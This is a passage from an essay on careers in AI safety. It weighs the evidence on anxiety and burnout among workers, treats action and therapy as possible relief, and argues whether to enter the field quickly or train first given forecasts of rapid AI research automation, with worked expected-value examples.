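The academic figures also vary widely. In the studies that Satinsky and colleagues pooled, the rate of anxiety ranged from 4% to 49%. In a 2025 study of about 1,225 doctoral students, *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57% passed the threshold for moderate-to-severe depression and 34% passed the one for anxiety. Whether people in AI safety look better or worse off than academics therefore depends on which study is used. The academic figures do show that strain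 can be widespread in a career unrelated to existential risk.

It also suggests some ordinary causes. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* reports more depression and anxiety among researchers who worked longer hours, felt like impostors or were lonely. These are correlations, and distress can make people lonely or slow at their work. An editorial in Nature (2025) described job security for early-career scientists as often precarious, which is also true of much AI safety work. This weakens another forum commenter's reply to the comparison, which was that AI safety is well funded and free of academia's money problems, so similar levels of distress must come from the subject itself.

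A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety offers better support for that view. The therapist described clients who find everything except AGI meaningless, or feel cut off from relatives who don't share their concern, and saw such problems far more often in these clients than in others. People who seek out a therapist are not typical of the field, but the therapist at least sees both groups and can compare them directly.

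Burnout, or something like it, can also happen without dread. An EA Forum writer had planned to go into finance, then decided that a technical career overseeing research funding, perhaps in AI or biotechnology, would do more good. The writer had always found programming and advanced maths painful, but ignored warnings about personal fit, having coped with military service and a very small budget. Near the end of a data science course, the writer became unable to concentrate on code. The same thing happened during a master's degree in computer science, and several years of unemployment followed.

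The writer was motivated by duty and was reluctant to use the word "burnout", having never worked very hard. Three months into an ordinary office job, the writer was working 55 hours a week without trouble. Poor fit and a lack of structure explain this story better than overwork or fear does.

The strain of AI safety work probably comes partly from short contracts and long hours and partly from thinking about catastrophe all day, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. Short contracts and long hours would strain a calm person too, so anyone considering a switch should look closely at the terms of the job. If thinking about catastrophe causes much of the strain, people who already have trouble with such thoughts should be more careful than others.

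### Action as relief

Some evidence points the other way. In Greenberg's survey, people said that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and that doing even something small was easier to bear than passive dread. Rodriguez called this a striking pattern in the interview, but wrote more cautiously in her summary that respondents "sometimes" reported it. She gave no number in either.

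The survey may have missed some of the benefit, because respondents rated how difficult the work had been for their mental health on a scale from "not at all" to "a lot". A couple complained that they could not say it had helped. One of them said the work had largely resolved their hopelessness, which had been among their biggest problems. In the largest survey of effective altruists, from 2022, most respondents said their involvement was neutral or good for their mental health, though people it had harmed were more likely to have left.

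For about a year from March 2023, a longtime volunteer with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, became more and more anxious while donating, helping AI safety projects and campaigning online. This period ended in a breakdown in the shower one evening and a decision to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant. The volunteer tells every new volunteer that action is "the antidote to anxiety", though some kinds of action did not stop their own fear from growing.

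The volunteer then founded a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, and began handing out flyers. The volunteer expected mockery, but almost everyone was friendly. After one meeting, a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency. The volunteer now feels anxious when taking action and depressed when not, but the anxiety is about presentations and talking to people rather than the end of the world. The volunteer says a lot of emotional processing also helped, and tells anyone in acute crisis to get well before doing anything else.

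Greenberg linked this kind of relief to behavioural activation, which he called one of the most effective treatments for depression. Depressed people stop doing things they enjoy or value, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. In the treatment, patients list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will like each one, then do them anyway and rate them afterwards. Usually they enjoy the activities more than they expected, which helps to break the cycle.

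This is a treatment for depression, which is not the same as dread, and its activities can be as ordinary as seeing friends. It supports the idea that a hopeless person should start doing things, but it doesn't imply that they should resign and retrain. A year of rejected applications could easily make hopelessness worse.

The relief people describe does not seem to require a new career either. The PauseAI volunteer was unpaid. A forum post called *If you are too stressed, walk away from the front lines* tells readers not to become alignment researchers because of stress, and suggests other ways to help, from talking to politicians to cooking pasta for a researcher. The post assumes that researchers will be the ones to save the world. One reader disagreed, believing there was no time to solve alignment unless campaigners first won a halt to AGI. If that reader is right, volunteers are doing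 some of the most important work, and a frightened person could join them without leaving their job.

Treatment is another option. Rethink Wellbeing, an organisation that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, offers a group course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. Participants reported that their symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by roughly 20–30%. Rethink Wellbeing published these figures itself and mentioned no comparison group, and people who sign up when they feel worst often improve without treatment. The therapy may also need adjusting. Greenberg pointed out that a common exercise, weighing the evidence for a worry, does not help people who have already done so and concluded that the danger is real.

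It therefore makes sense for a frightened person to try something small first, such as a few evenings a month with a local group, or a course of therapy. If the dread eases, they can decide about their career based on fit and impact. If it doesn't, they have less reason to expect a full-time job in AI safety to relieve it, and they will still have their old job.

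## The case for moving fast because time may be short

Trying something small before resigning makes sense if there is plenty of time. Some people in AI safety think there may be very little time, and that someone who spends years preparing could finish after governments and companies have made the decisions that matter.

### Why early work might count for more

Much depends on when AI can do AI research by itself. In his May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd said that each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, which would expand the research workforce about a thousandfold. The companies would still have a limited number of chips, but research should speed up a great deal, and the better AI it produced would do better research. He cited an estimate from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, that five years of progress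 could plausibly happen in one.

A doctorate finished in 2032 may be of little use if AI takes over the research in 2028. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, therefore told readers to "speedrun everything". Someone who plans to spend a year at an unrelated machine learning company to earn credentials for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company now.

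Work done soon may also achieve more because so few people are doing it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by 2035. In the 2027 world, the US government will have made no major investment in AI safety research, and countries will have no binding agreements about the most powerful AI. In the 2035 world, governments and philanthropists will have had years to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it, so one more person will probably make less difference.

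An EA Forum writer compared the coming period to March 2020, when years of pandemic planning, or the lack of it, suddenly mattered. Some of the people who mattered most then had prepared for years, while others were well placed and reacted quickly. The writer had seen several people go from knowing very little about AI policy to being a leading expert on some narrow part of it within 12 months. By comparison, spending six years on a PhD before doing anything useful seemed "insane" to the writer.

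### What METR found at Anthropic

The case for urgency became stronger in November 2026, when METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

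The figure of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

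A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it implies a far larger change in what each researcher can do. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

- Models improve through greater computing power and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
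- Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get through four to nine times as much work.
- Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra called the last number very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

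Forecasters moved their dates forward within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Previously even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Todd reached a similar date by extending the trend in Anthropic's internal data. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he estimated that Anthropic's model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

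These forecasts agree partly because both rely on Anthropic's data. If that data overstates progress on real research, both dates are probably too early.

### Will a newcomer still have research to do?

Rapid automation is a reason to hurry, but it also makes technical research a worse choice for beginners. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* describes a scenario in which people do most of the research until the end of 2026, AI does most of it from 2027, and by the end of 2028 people can no longer contribute to the technical side. Safety researchers outside AI companies probably become irrelevant during this period.

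Todd was more hopeful, pointing out that partial automation often makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their numbers have grown even though AI is good at this. Software engineers increasingly manage teams of AI agents, and some say they are busier because so much code needs checking. Todd expected skills like these to become more valuable until AI can do nearly everything, after which their value would fall.

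But this mainly helps people with enough experience to check an AI's work, as the employers MATS interviewed had found. A newcomer in a hurry may do better in policy, communications or operations. Todd thought people could enter these fields within a couple of months, but openings there are competitive too.

### Students and established professionals

Todd's advice on timing starts from three scenarios:

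- The people at the leading companies are right. An automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
- They are somewhat too optimistic. Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power push the automated researcher into the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out of steam or becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

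Some people say everyone should plan for the first scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it, and adjust later if it doesn't happen. Todd objected that many people can do very little in that scenario. A student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years of working their way up in government, they might be 10 or 100 times more able to help. They could reasonably bet on the second scenario, even though they might be too late.

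According to Todd, a person's ability to help rises with time, while the leverage of work on AI falls as more people join in. He suggested aiming for the point where the two curves cross. More exactly, another year of preparation is worthwhile if it improves someone's ability enough to make up for the lost leverage and the risk of being too late. If leverage falls by 20% a year and there is a 20% chance each year that AI takes over the work, a year of preparation must make the person at least 56% more effective, since 1 / (0.8 × 0.8) is about 1.56. A student might manage that, but a senior official with twenty years' experience almost certainly couldn't.

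Todd therefore told younger people to give more weight to the medium-term scenario and established people to concentrate on the short one. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, he wrote that, as a rough guide, people under 24 should usually build career capital, people over 30 should usually use their existing skills, and those in between could do either.

### A worked example

Imagine that someone can enter AI safety work now or train first, and that only the short and medium scenarios are possible. Entering now produces 1 unit of useful work in either. Training first produces nothing in the short scenario, because it finishes too late, and 10 units in the medium one. The person thinks the short scenario is 60% likely. Let *v* be the value of a unit of work in the short scenario, compared with a unit in the medium one. Then

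entering now = 0.6 × *v* + 0.4 × 1

training first = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Entering now is the better choice only if 0.6 × *v* is greater than 3.6, so *v* must be greater than 6. Even someone who thinks the short scenario is more likely than not should therefore train first, unless work done in that scenario is worth more than six times as much.

The answer changes quickly if training adds less. The table shows how large *v* must be for entering now to win.

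| Units produced in the medium scenario after training | Short scenario 30% likely | Short scenario 60% likely | Short scenario 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At 60%, entering now is the better choice even when work is equally valuable in both scenarios, as long as training would produce less than 2.5 units. Many experienced people are in this position. They would learn something from another degree but would not become ten times more useful.

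Fear can affect the result by changing how likely the short scenario seems. Someone who feels it is 80% likely, when the evidence supports 30%, will set the bar for leaving university about nine times too low.

Forethought estimated that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more in the medium scenario than in the short one. On that estimate, *v* would reach 6 only if a unit of work reduced the risk of takeover about eight or nine times as much in the short scenario as in the medium one. In Forethought's view, researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably concentrate on the short scenario. These people gain least from further training, so acting now comes out better for them in the table anyway.

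A first-year university student did a similar calculation on the EA Forum. The student assumed that slow preparation would produce 50 units in the medium scenario and a sprint 2, while in the short scenario a sprint would produce 5 and preparation nothing. With those numbers, sprinting was better only if the short scenario was at least 91% likely. That threshold depends heavily on the 50, which the student admitted was made up.

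The value of zero for training in the short scenario may also be too low. Todd expected unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, while companies and governments decide how to use it. If a trained person could still produce half a unit in the short scenario, *v* would have to be greater than 12 for entering now to be the better choice. But if AI does all the useful work soon after it automates research, zero is about right.

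### The three-month route

The choice is less stark in practice, because people can start entering the field while they still have a job. Todd described a route that some people have completed in a few months:

1. Read enough to understand the main problems, the range of views on timelines and who works on what, then take a course such as one of BlueDot Impact's.
2. Choose a broad kind of work, such as operations, policy, communications or technical research, and find organisations that do it.
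3. Talk to people there. Ask how someone with your skills could help, and what you should do next to be in the best position for the job in three months.
4. Apply for many jobs and fellowships.
5. In any spare time, make something you can show employers, such as a piece of software or a series of articles.
6. Reassess. If offers arrive, take the best one and review it after a year or two.

80,000 Hours estimated that the reading and conversations would take someone with work experience 20 to 200 hours. Over three months, that is about 1.5 to 15 hours a week. Someone could fit the lower end around almost any job, but 15 hours a week would take most of their evenings.

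One of the organisation's advisers wrote that almost everyone they had advised who found work in AI safety had followed steps like these. This does not show how many others followed the steps without finding such work. Todd acknowledged that many of the jobs are very competitive, and offered two fallbacks.

One option is to spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever possible, including in a startup, in government or on a different cause. The other is to help from one's present job. People can donate, and Todd gave the example of METR, whose staff he said had described about 30 excellent projects but had capacity for only one or two in the next quarter. People can also explain the risks to others or campaign. Todd wanted a pause in AI development at some point and doubted that companies would agree to one without political pressure, which anyone can help to build.

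Much of this route also tests fit. People can discover that the reading bores them, or get poor feedback on a sample project, before they give up a salary. The first few evenings would therefore be much the same whether someone followed Holden Karnofsky's advice to wait for a great fit or Todd's advice to act within months.

The conflict returns when the next step is full-time, as many fellowships are, or requires leaving university. A student due to graduate in 2028 asked the EA Forum about dropping out. A doctoral student expected AI to be able to do their own PhD soon, but still advised almost everyone against leaving without an excellent alternative. They suspected that employers might come to value degrees more, because AI will help weak candidates do well on test tasks.

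### Forecasts that keep moving

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* originally put the median date for AGI at 2027. In February 2026 the writer moved it to the end of 2029, explaining that their predictions for 2025 had been slightly too bullish and that progress had affected the world less than expected, but still stood by the practical advice. Two months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo made his median for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's finding and the forecasts for 2027 came after that.

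These people predicted slightly different things, and the latest evidence deserves more weight than a revision made nine months earlier. But anyone who changed career plans with each new date would have done so three times in 2026. An irreversible step, such as giving up a degree, should make sense under more than one of these forecasts.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written earlier in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that nobody should plan around a single date for the arrival of AI that transforms the world. His own median was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. He thought experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrower range, and that many of them have wide ranges themselves.

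Ord's example was writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. He guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. If METR's finding raised the chance of being too late to 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value and would have to be 2.5 times as good as a quicker project to match it. Some books and careers would still be worth choosing, but fewer than Ord supposed.

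He did not think uncertainty excused delay. He compared the situation to a race that might be a sprint or a marathon, and wanted governments in particular to do more to prepare in case AI arrived early.

### Is staying put the safe choice?

People who are unsure about changing jobs often treat their present one as the default. The economist Steven Levitt tested whether staying put makes people happier in *Heads or Tails* (2021). People struggling with a decision tossed a virtual coin on a website, which recorded more than 20,000 tosses in a year. For important decisions, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one. Six months later, they reported being happier than those whose coin came up for staying as they were. Because the coin was random, the difference can't be explained by happier or bolder people choosing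 to change.

Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. The participants were undecided enough to consult a coin, so the result applies best to someone who has tried some AI safety work, has a realistic offer and still can't choose. It offers less support to someone who wants to resign in a panic with nothing arranged. Levitt also measured happiness, not how well people did in their new jobs, and someone who moves into AI safety to reduce the risk needs to do the work well.
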